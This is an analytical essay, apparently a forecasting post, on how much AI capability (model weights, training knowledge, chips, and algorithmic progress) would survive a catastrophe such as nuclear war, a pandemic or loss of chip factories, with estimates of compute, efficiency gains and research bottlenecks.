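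Elsewhere on the same page, Yarrow Bouchard explains that people who need to keep data for a long time mostly do what Bergman describes. Copying files to ordinary hard drives every so often costs far less than buying special long-lasting media. The market for such media is so small that the company behind one durable type of optical disc went bankrupt. Bouchard's example is CLOCKSS, an archive that keeps 61.4 million academic papers and 550,000 books at 12 sites. An archive of open models could work the same way, and at a terabyte each, the hundred best would need only about a hundred terabytes per site.

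Tom Davidson, in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, thinks that survivors who tried hard to save a superintelligence's weights would very likely succeed. Davidson works at Forethought, the research organisation to which MacAskill presented his draft. He suggests that survivors could ask the AI for advice for the first couple of decades, including how to move the weights from solid-state drives to hard drives and then to something more durable, and how to keep some chips running or make new ones with the least effort. He calls this a hunch.

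The failure rates in the previous section offer some support for Davidson's figure of a couple of decades. At a steady loss of 4 per cent a year, 44 per cent of chips would still work after 20 years, and at 9 per cent about 15 per cent would. Either would leave far more than the few dozen needed to run one model, although a sharp rise in failures with age could leave too few. His plan also assumes that the survivors are organised and have electricity, and that the AI they saved is superintelligent. Today's open models would give much weaker advice.

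Much of the disagreement is about whether people would keep copying the weights to new drives. After a pandemic or a war that left some countries functioning, somebody almost certainly would, since the work takes a few hours every few years. If a collapse stopped drive production everywhere, each transfer would use up a drive from an ageing stock, and copying might end after a few decades. Other commenters doubted that recovery would take much more than a century, or pointed out that even a ten-year setback could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period. Digital copies are far more likely to survive ten years than a hundred.

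MacAskill recommends putting the most important knowledge on paper, microfilm or etched metal, which people can read with simple tools. That works for text but not for models, since even a 7-billion-weight model would fill more than two million pages at one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page. Film that stores data as tiny dots would suit models better. GitHub, a website for sharing code, put 21 terabytes on 186 reels of such film for its Arctic Code Vault, in a disused mine in Svalbard. At that density, a trillion-weight model would take about nine reels. Survivors would need fairly sophisticated equipment to read the film, as MacAskill notes of durable media generally.

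Software is a smaller problem for running a model than for training one. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c runs Meta's Llama 2 in about 700 lines of plain code, without AI libraries. A few dozen printed pages could therefore hold a working program and a description of the layout of the weights file.

MacAskill is probably right that few of the old chips would still work after a century, so people would need new hardware to run the models. But a small model needs only a few gigabytes of memory, which ordinary home computers had by about 2010. If the weights had survived, a society that had rebuilt computing to roughly that level could run a 7-billion-weight model, slowly, years before it could make a modern AI chip.

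## Would the knowledge of how to build AI survive?

People with surviving weights could run a model and adapt it, but they would need much more knowledge to train a new one. Some of that knowledge is in published papers and code, some is in the private files of a few companies, and some is skill that engineers gained by doing the work and mostly never wrote down.

### Published papers and code

Published knowledge of how to build AI is so widely held that it would probably survive anything short of a collapse lasting decades. Nobody has counted the copies of the research, but there must be a great many. Git, the program most developers use to share code, normally gives everyone who downloads a project its complete history. Almost every AI server has PyTorch installed, often alongside libraries with readable code for hundreds of model designs. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences,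 received more than 20,000 papers in 2025, so tens of thousands of people know at least part of the published work.

Some developers publish everything needed to repeat their training run. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, trained on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's. Its developers released the code, settings, data mixtures and a saved copy of the model from each major stage of training. Survivors with those copies could skip the compute-intensive early stages and continue from a later one.

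Fully open models are fairly good. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 is the best fully open model of its size and comes within a few points of strong open-weights models in mathematics and programming. But the largest fully open model it beat has 70 billion weights, while the best open-weights models have a trillion or more. Survivors would have complete instructions for building a good medium-sized model but only partial ones for a model near the frontier.

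Training data takes up far more room than papers or code. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists several open recipes, including Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and Yulan-Mini, which needed only 1.1 trillion. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 44 and 4.4 terabytes of text. The smaller dataset would fit on one ordinary hard drive, but few people have a reason to keep it, so copies of it are probably much rarer than copies of the recipes. Survivors could gather new text from whatever archives were left, though cleaning it would be slow.

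### Laboratory secrets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish little about how they train their best models. The details are in internal documents and code, which a company may keep in only a few data centres behind its own logins and encryption. Staff remember some of the details. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Companies may also be keeping a growing share of AI research secret. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* links the movement of young researchers into large firms with a shift from open science towards proprietary work.

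These secrets have tended not to last. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured between closed and open models is a rough guide to how long such a lead lasts now.

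On this evidence, most of what only the leading companies know probably represents less than a year's work. Survivors would need longer than a year to rediscover it, though, because the laboratories that caught up had thousands of chips and could question the leader's model as customers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on answers from its model Claude. Even developers who know that a method works need to run experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

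Survivors would have the advantage of knowing what is possible, which no war could easily take away. They would already know that a large transformer can learn to write programs and that training it to reason is worth the effort.

### Skill

Few people have trained a large model, and published accounts leave out much of what they learned. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that research papers show only what worked. Tunstall, in the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, adds that most of the important decisions never reach the final paper. He mentions a bug in tensor parallelism, the splitting of one layer's arithmetic across several GPUs, that spoiled a training run for days without being noticed. Hugging Face had already published a long manual on this kind of parallelism earlier in 2025.

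Meta's researchers had a similar experience in 2022, when they tried to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from two years before. They had the GPT-3 paper and about a thousand GPUs, but they had to restart the job by hand at least 35 times in two months, mostly because of hardware failures, and sometimes went back to an earlier saved copy when training became unstable. The finished model performed roughly as well as GPT-3. Their inexperience at that scale slowed them but didn't stop them, and they published their log so that others could learn from it.

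AI companies seem to think that the best researchers are very scarce. *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, a Reuters report in Gulf Times, compares recruiting them to recruiting professional athletes. But differences in pay may exaggerate differences in skill. Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers notes that even a small edge is worth a lot of money when a billion people use the result, so a researcher who earns a hundred times more need not be a hundred times better. Survivors repeating a known result could probably manage with researchers who were very good but not the best.

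Research judgement would matter more to anyone trying to go beyond the old models. The same essay describes a hypothetical laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher learns three useful things from them, and a very good one learns two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two. A group with few chips would be in the same position.

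MacAskill's claim that practical expertise would be lost is about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He argues that a collapse killing 90 to 99 per cent of people would kill most of the field's few researchers and leave the rest struggling to survive. The same arithmetic applies to people who have run large training jobs. If there were 2,000 of them (an invented figure), a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people at random would leave about 20. They might be on different continents, and each would know only part of the job, such as the network or the data. A war that hit the San Francisco area or Beijing would kill a larger share of them. If only the chip factories were lost, all 2,000 would survive, although some would find other work if chips ran short.

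### Would it fit in a small book?

One commenter on MacAskill's essay took nearly the opposite view, writing that the most important algorithmic insights would fit in a small book if readers were prepared to do a lot of tedious work to apply them.

There is good evidence that two ideas that can be explained briefly account for most of the efficiency gains in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from the "Chinchilla" rule for how much data to use for a model of a given size. The original transformer paper is about 15 pages long, and the Chinchilla rule is to use roughly 20 tokens of training text for every weight.

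Something close to the small book already exists. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* describes a free manual of nearly 100 pages and 30,000 words on training with many GPUs. Hugging Face based it on more than 4,000 experiments and a year of GPU time, so readers can use the results without repeating the work. For beginners, *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a code library with a course, a first-model tutorial and source code meant for reading. A few volunteers could print the manual and the course and put copies in libraries.

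Small models are also cheap to reproduce. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in 24 hours on one server with eight H100s, which cost $672 to rent. *Puro-2B* describes training a model comparable to Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, on gaming cards for under $5,090. But Karpathy is one of the most experienced people in the field, and both projects had the internet and a working supply of parts. They are therefore stronger evidence that the methods are simple than that someone new to the field could follow them after a catastrophe.

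The book would also leave out the data. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, discussed below, argues that much of the recent improvement came from better training data, including text written by other models and exercises designed to teach particular skills. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on this data, and no book could hold it. The commenter is probably right about algorithms, but the "tedious work" is larger than it sounds. With a few experienced people left, a small group might need months to train a decent small model. If the collapse lasted so long that nobody with experience was left, people would first have to learn programming and mathematics from books, and MacAskill's pessimism would be easier to justify.

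### How much computing power better methods save

Algorithmic efficiency is about how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computation, researchers say that effective compute has doubled:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Survivors would inherit every gain published before the catastrophe, so matching an old model would take fewer resources than building it did. The size of the saving depends on the rate of those gains, which researchers measure in very different ways.

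*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and related each model's score *C* to its training computation *F*:

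*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, which were built with the same methods. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which models are used to calculate *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of four and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

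The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that campaigns against the rapid development of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures only how fast others can match an ability that somebody has already reached. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a trend over time to the models that reached that level with the least computation. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median trend and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the trends. MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold in the coming year, with a range of 2 to 200.

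One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score believable, if slightly high, but thought it overstated real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that all estimate progress at roughly three to four times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the Epoch AI studies, guesses ten times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day.

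DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours. Without any gains, the two dozen chips of a small university cluster would need about 13 years to repeat it. The table uses simple arithmetic to show how long they would need after three years of progress at each of these rates.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | GPU-hours needed | Time on 24 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 103,000 | 6 months |
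| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 13,000 | 22 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 2,800 | 5 days |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 680 | 28 hours |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 13 | Half an hour |

The last row is hard to believe, and the one above it is also doubtful. Some of the fastest catching up relies on distillation. Survivors who had lost every model at the level they wanted would have no stronger model to learn from, and if one had survived, they could copy it. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the training run, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which finds that a decade of gains might come to only 20-fold in tiny runs. Its experiments were very small, so applying its results to real models requires a large extrapolation.

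It seems safer for survivors to assume that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three to six each year. Even at a factor of three, a model that once needed a large company's cluster would be within a university's reach after a few years, provided somebody had published the methods and the survivors had good data.

### Could surviving models supply the missing expertise?

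A surviving model could teach much of the published literature to a group without an expert, because its training data probably included a great deal of it. The group could test the model's advice in a small training run before relying on it in a large one.

The surviving model would know much less about leading companies' private methods, which are mostly missing from public text. It is also unclear how much the model would help a beginner. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier, and treats this as a sign of help from AI. But those contributors were professional programmers who could tell good code from bad.

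Survivors could use distillation to copy some skills from one model to another, even if nobody knew how to train a model to have them from scratch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Smaller copies perform worse. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a 32-billion-weight copy scored 62.1 and a 1.5-billion-weight copy scored 33.8.

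### Would safety knowledge survive as well?

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay thought that losing alignment knowledge would be worse if people still knew how to build powerful AI, so it was a mistake to ask only how much alignment knowledge would be lost. The commenter then became less sure, because if computing power were the main limit, knowing how to build capable systems might help people do useful safety research during the second attempt.

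Knowledge of how to train and use models seems more likely to survive than knowledge of how they go wrong, because far more people have it and survivors would have an immediate use for it. MacAskill's list of what would be lost includes which training tricks worked, what failed and why, and how to interpret confusing behaviour that might be a warning sign. Much of this is experience held within a few companies.

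Some safety methods would survive along with the recipes, however. A third commenter noted that many current alignment techniques, such as those based on reinforcement learning (training by reward), are close to the ones that make models capable, so people who rediscovered one would probably rediscover the other. The open Instella-MoE release supports this, since it covers the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions and prefer some answers to others. The commenter was less sure whether today's techniques would work on systems much more capable than people, so even a complete archive of them might not be enough.

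Someone else in the discussion asked whether it would be silly to print AI safety papers and store them somewhere safe. MacAskill didn't think so, since it would cost very little and might be worth a lot. Another reader had already built a downloadable archive but hadn't updated it for a couple of years.

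## What could survivors train, and could AI improve without new chips?

A group with surviving chips could estimate in advance how large a training run it could manage, because the total depends on only four quantities:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed a cluster achieves on average. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because jobs crash. For 100,000 H100e running at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the sum is

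100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's database of models lists the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In three months, 100,000 chips could therefore do more than ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about half of that used to train Grok 4.

Two published runs support the 35 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours would have produced 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips had run at full speed. By a standard rule, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 per cent of the maximum. Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 30.8 million GPU-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give 34 per cent. Both companies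 had experienced staff and good networks, so survivors would probably achieve a lower percentage.

The table applies the same formula to four cluster sizes. The second column counts copies of the largest open model, which needs about 40 H100s per copy.

| H100e | Run and adapt | FLOP in 90 days | Match | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 copies | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 in 22 months, Grok 4 in 45 years | Only by testing new methods on small models |
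| 10,000 | 250 copies | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 in nine weeks, Grok 4 in four and a half years | Slowly, with few large experiments |
| 100,000 | 2,500 copies | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4 in a week, Grok 4 in five and a half months | Possible if better methods keep coming |
| 1 million | 25,000 copies | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | GPT-4 in 16 hours, Grok 4 in 17 days | Possible, with room for many large experiments |

The smallest of these clusters, with 1,000 H100e, could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in just under four months. At the other end of the range, a single campus such as Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100e, could probably match Grok 4 in about eight weeks.

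The 100,000 row is about the size of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 100,000 H100e, growing to about 400,000 a year later. Survivors with 100,000 H100e would have roughly the hardware that the leading laboratory had nine months after it released GPT-4, along with the methods and open models that have appeared since.

Grok 4 may no longer be the largest training run. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the trend continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 took 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 H100e would need about two years to repeat it. By the cautious estimates in the previous section, each year of progress in methods would cut all of these times by a factor of three to six.

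The table also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers on whether AI could speed up its own development. A group that divided 100,000 H100e in the same way would have 10,000 for the final run, which in 90 days would be only slightly larger than GPT-4's. Survivors repeating a published recipe could skip most of the experiments, but for those trying to advance beyond it, the row above the one for their total number of chips is a closer guide to what they could train.

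### Chips in different places

The formula treats all the chips as one machine, but in ordinary training the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step. This takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but can take far longer than the computing when the chips are in different cities.

For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If each training step takes ten seconds to compute, chips that exchanged corrections after every step would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

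Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies, and all continue from the averaged model. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same 70-billion-weight model would train for 83 minutes and then spend 19 minutes communicating, so communication would take 18 per cent of the time. Compressing the changes to a quarter of their size would reduce that to about 5 per cent.

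Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run took 42 days, and the chips were computing at least 83 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B, from 2026, seems to be the largest run of this kind with a full published account. Participants connected over the ordinary internet trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That is roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A thousand H100e in one building could have done it in 16 days.

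Much larger runs have also spanned several sites, but over private fibre. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. If the world lost only its chip factories, these links would still work, and large companies could keep training across several campuses. After a nuclear war, survivors would more likely have connections like those Covenant-72B used, or worse.

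Slow links cause other problems besides waiting. The copies drift apart between exchanges, more so as more sites take part, and averaging them recovers only part of what a single cluster would have learned from the same text. Each site must also hold the whole model in memory. Training needs around 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store corrections and running averages as well as the weights, so a trillion-weight model takes at least 200 H100s at every site. A university with two dozen chips could join a run for a smaller model but not that one. If the sites have different chips, the fast ones either wait for the slow ones or do more steps between exchanges, which adds to the drift.

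Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, suffer much less when chips are scattered. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that succeeded. Generating the attempts is inference, which scattered machines do well, and a million answers of 2,000 tokens come to only about 8 gigabytes of text. Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. One good cluster still has to do the learning and send out updated weights from time to time. A growing share of recent progress comes from this stage, so survivors with one medium-sized cluster and many small ones could use both. Ten thousand chips spread across ten cities would be less useful for pre-training than 10,000 in one hall, but nearly as useful for generating practice answers or serving users.

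### Could better software replace new chips?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development: improving the software (the algorithms and data behind AI), designing better chips, and helping to build more factories to produce more chips. Without working fabs, the second and third would be unavailable, at least until somebody rebuilt the fabs. Any improvement during the shortage would have to come through software.

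Some researchers think AI could improve a great deal through better software alone. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can do all the work of AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These are years at the recent pace, which came from both more chips and better software, so software would also have to make up for the missing chips. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a similar point and gives a median guess of about a million-fold increase in effective compute in the first year after full automation.

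These forecasts start with AI that can fully replace human researchers at a well-equipped company that is moving as fast as it can. Survivors might have neither that AI nor such a company. A million-fold gain would also require a great many experiments, and the main dispute is over how many a fixed stock of chips can run.

#### The argument about bottlenecks

AI research needs thought to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. If AI supplied unlimited thought while the number of chips stayed the same, progress might continue because researchers would choose better experiments, or it might slow down because many ideas would go untested.

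Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It describes how easily one input can take the place of another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the result. In the usual formula, research effort *R* depends on computing power *K* and labour *L* as

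*R* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of computing power.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but points out that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. It cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ were similar for AI research, and researchers and chips had equal weight, even an infinite number of researchers could raise research effort only about fivefold on the same chips.

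Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and the computing power used for research. The price of computing fell greatly relative to wages over that period. If firms responded by using much more computing power per employee, then computing power can replace labor fairly easily. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

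Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest model, because realistic experiments grow as leading models do. These experiments have become more expensive. With the same data and only this measure changed, σ came out at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without more large experiments.

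So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, the most important data, and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs. The two figures may define "training" differently. Still, Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio varied over the years, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

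σ would matter to survivors because they would have fewer chips than before, not just a fixed number, and the debate hardly addresses that situation. The table shows the formula's results with equal weights.

| σ | Basis | Research effort with a tenth of the chips and the same researchers | Most that unlimited researchers could achieve with unchanged chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computing power | 46% | No limit |
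| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 24% | 5 times |
| Near 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | 10% | No gain |

The last row assumes that survivors still want experiments as large as those before the catastrophe. If they limited their largest model to a tenth of the size, they could run as many relevant experiments as before. But they would be learning about smaller models, and some of the lessons might not apply to larger models once chips were plentiful again.

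The ceiling in the right-hand column depends on the questionable assumption that laboratories are now balanced between chips and people. The formula would give the same fivefold ceiling for a laboratory with the same chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee, although hiring a few thousand normal researchers there would help far more. If today's laboratories are short of good researchers, the real ceiling is higher, and losing some chips would hurt less than the table implies. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year while the world's chips grew about 3.3-fold, which suggests that researchers have become scarcer relative to chips, but not dramatically.

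#### How fast a fixed stock could improve

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would speed up without any growth in people or chips, which is close to the survivors' situation. Better methods produce better AI, the better AI helps with research, and the research finds better methods. Progress accelerates only if the effects around this loop multiply to more than one:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better methods on AI > 1

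They estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, the index rises 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The loop then sustains itself if one extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, because the return of 1 multiplied by 0.15 and 6.5 is about 1.

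They estimate that the real figure is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they have no direct measurement of how AI affects the whole research process.

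Below the threshold, progress would continue, but each year's proportional gain would be smaller than the last, because ideas get harder to find and nobody is adding researchers or chips. For a rough calculation, suppose research effort stays at its old level and, in line with a return of 1, produces the same absolute gain in efficiency every year. If the starting rate would have tripled efficiency in a year, methods would be about 6.5 times more efficient after five years without help from AI, and about 17 times more efficient with the 9 per cent feedback. If the number of researchers and chips had kept growing, five years of tripling would have made methods 243 times more efficient.

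On the same index, a 17-fold gain is worth about 18 points, slightly more than the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. That would still be a large improvement, but it would take five years, while the industry recently made a similar one in less than two. If survivors had a tenth of the chips, 24 per cent of the research effort and no help from AI, their methods would improve only about 2.3-fold in five years, or about 5 points. These estimates depend on several uncertain numbers, so they are mainly useful for comparing the scale of the cases.

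The answer could depend on when the catastrophe happens. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 per cent is rising, since each new generation of models has helped researchers more than the last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If a model good enough to cross the threshold survived on enough chips, its holders could in principle keep accelerating AI progress without new chips. They might instead progress quickly for a short time and then stall. AI is better at tasks with quick tests that use few resources, such as making software run faster, and some of those tasks have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

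Cunningham and colleagues also model a second kind of feedback, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data, which are used to make better AI. This loop has probably driven much of the recent growth. Survivors could still spend AI revenue on data and electricity, but not on new chips, because nobody would be making them.

#### Methods that need scale

The estimates so far ignore the tendency of better methods to help large training runs more than small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of it:

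*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. A better method helps only while there is enough computing power to use it. If training compute stops growing, ability levels off at *T*², however good the methods become. If a group lost nine-tenths of its training compute, its ability would fall to a hundredth of its former level, not a tenth, because its methods would also lose most of their value.

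The true relationship is probably much weaker. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and had little reason to look for other methods. If chips became scarce for ten years, many talented researchers would turn to making small runs work well. No one knows how much they would find, and their discoveries might help the largest models less than the small ones most survivors would have.

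*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology that matter to a group with few chips: letting the same chips do more research work, and shrinking the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks can slow research even if AI does its own part with almost no computing power. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would probably be the harder part of the problem for survivors.

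### How long would losing chips delay a state?

A quantitative model of military strikes on AI computing power in the United States and China comes closest to directly estimating how much a sudden loss of chips would delay AI development. It came out of the debate over whether rival powers would sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, which Delaney summarizes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The model projects when each country would reach a level of effective compute corresponding to a very advanced AI system. It then removes some of the country's chips, its future supply, or both, and recalculates the date.

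Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's chips hardly delays it in reaching its target if the supply continues, because production grows so fast each year that new chips soon make up for the loss. Losing the leading chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The delay is longest if the loss comes early, because stopping production makes little difference once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. Losing both chips and factories doesn't lengthen the peak delay much, but the loss can come later and still cause a long delay, because a country that has lost its stock depends more on future production.

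Across the scenarios, the delays are roughly one to five years. For a loss in the last year before superintelligence, none exceeds three years.

In the model, the government can pool the surviving chips by giving nine-tenths of them to the country's leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research and training. This almost makes up for the loss of both chips and factories. When only the factories are lost, the leading company can even end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

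For example, suppose the leading company has 15 per cent of a country's chips and, as in the model, spends 37 per cent of its computing power on customers. It then uses about 9.5 per cent of the national total for research and training. If the country loses nine-tenths of its chips and the company receives nine-tenths of what is left, it has 9 per cent of the old total, almost as much as it used for research and training before. The other companies and all their users bear the loss. So the share of chips that survives matters less than who can bring them together.

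The strike model's short delays depend on strong feedback from AI research. Its software progress comes from a forecast in which AI increasingly does the research itself, so AI keeps improving quickly on the remaining chips. If the feedback is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, software would make up less of the loss and the delays would be longer. The short delays would be easier to believe if AI had passed their threshold before the catastrophe. The model also assumes that only chips are destroyed and that the state will spend whatever it takes to keep building. According to the same analysis, though, private investors would be reluctant to pay for new data centres that an enemy might attack.

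#### Applying the delays to each catastrophe

The loss of the leading fabs fits these assumptions best, because society would still be working and a government could order companies to share their chips. It might not, because taking nine-tenths of a country's AI chips would shut down services that hundreds of millions of people use. The chips would also be in many buildings and of several incompatible types, so a pooled fleet would be less capable than a single cluster with the same total H100e. Even a rich country at peace doesn't build everything it plans. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

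After a nuclear war, delays would be at least as long as those in the model. The invented scenario in the third section leaves 5 to 8 million H100e, far more than any run in the table needs. But a damaged country would also need researchers, electricity and connections to use them, and the model leaves out these losses. A government that could power only 10,000 H100e would need four and a half years to repeat Grok 4 by the old methods, even if it had a million more without power. It would do better to use its computing power to adapt a surviving open model. The "state that keeps building" might also be one that had few chips before the war and suffered little damage, but no one has modelled that case so far.

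A pandemic would leave plenty of chips but perhaps few researchers. If the formula weights researchers and chips equally, losing nine-tenths of the researchers cuts research effort to 46, 24 or 10 per cent of its former level, the same as losing nine-tenths of the chips. AI that could do research would be most valuable in this case, because idle chips could run it in place of the missing researchers. If some tasks still needed people, the few remaining experts would limit the pace, however many copies of the model were running. The strike model removes only chips, so it is of little use for this case.

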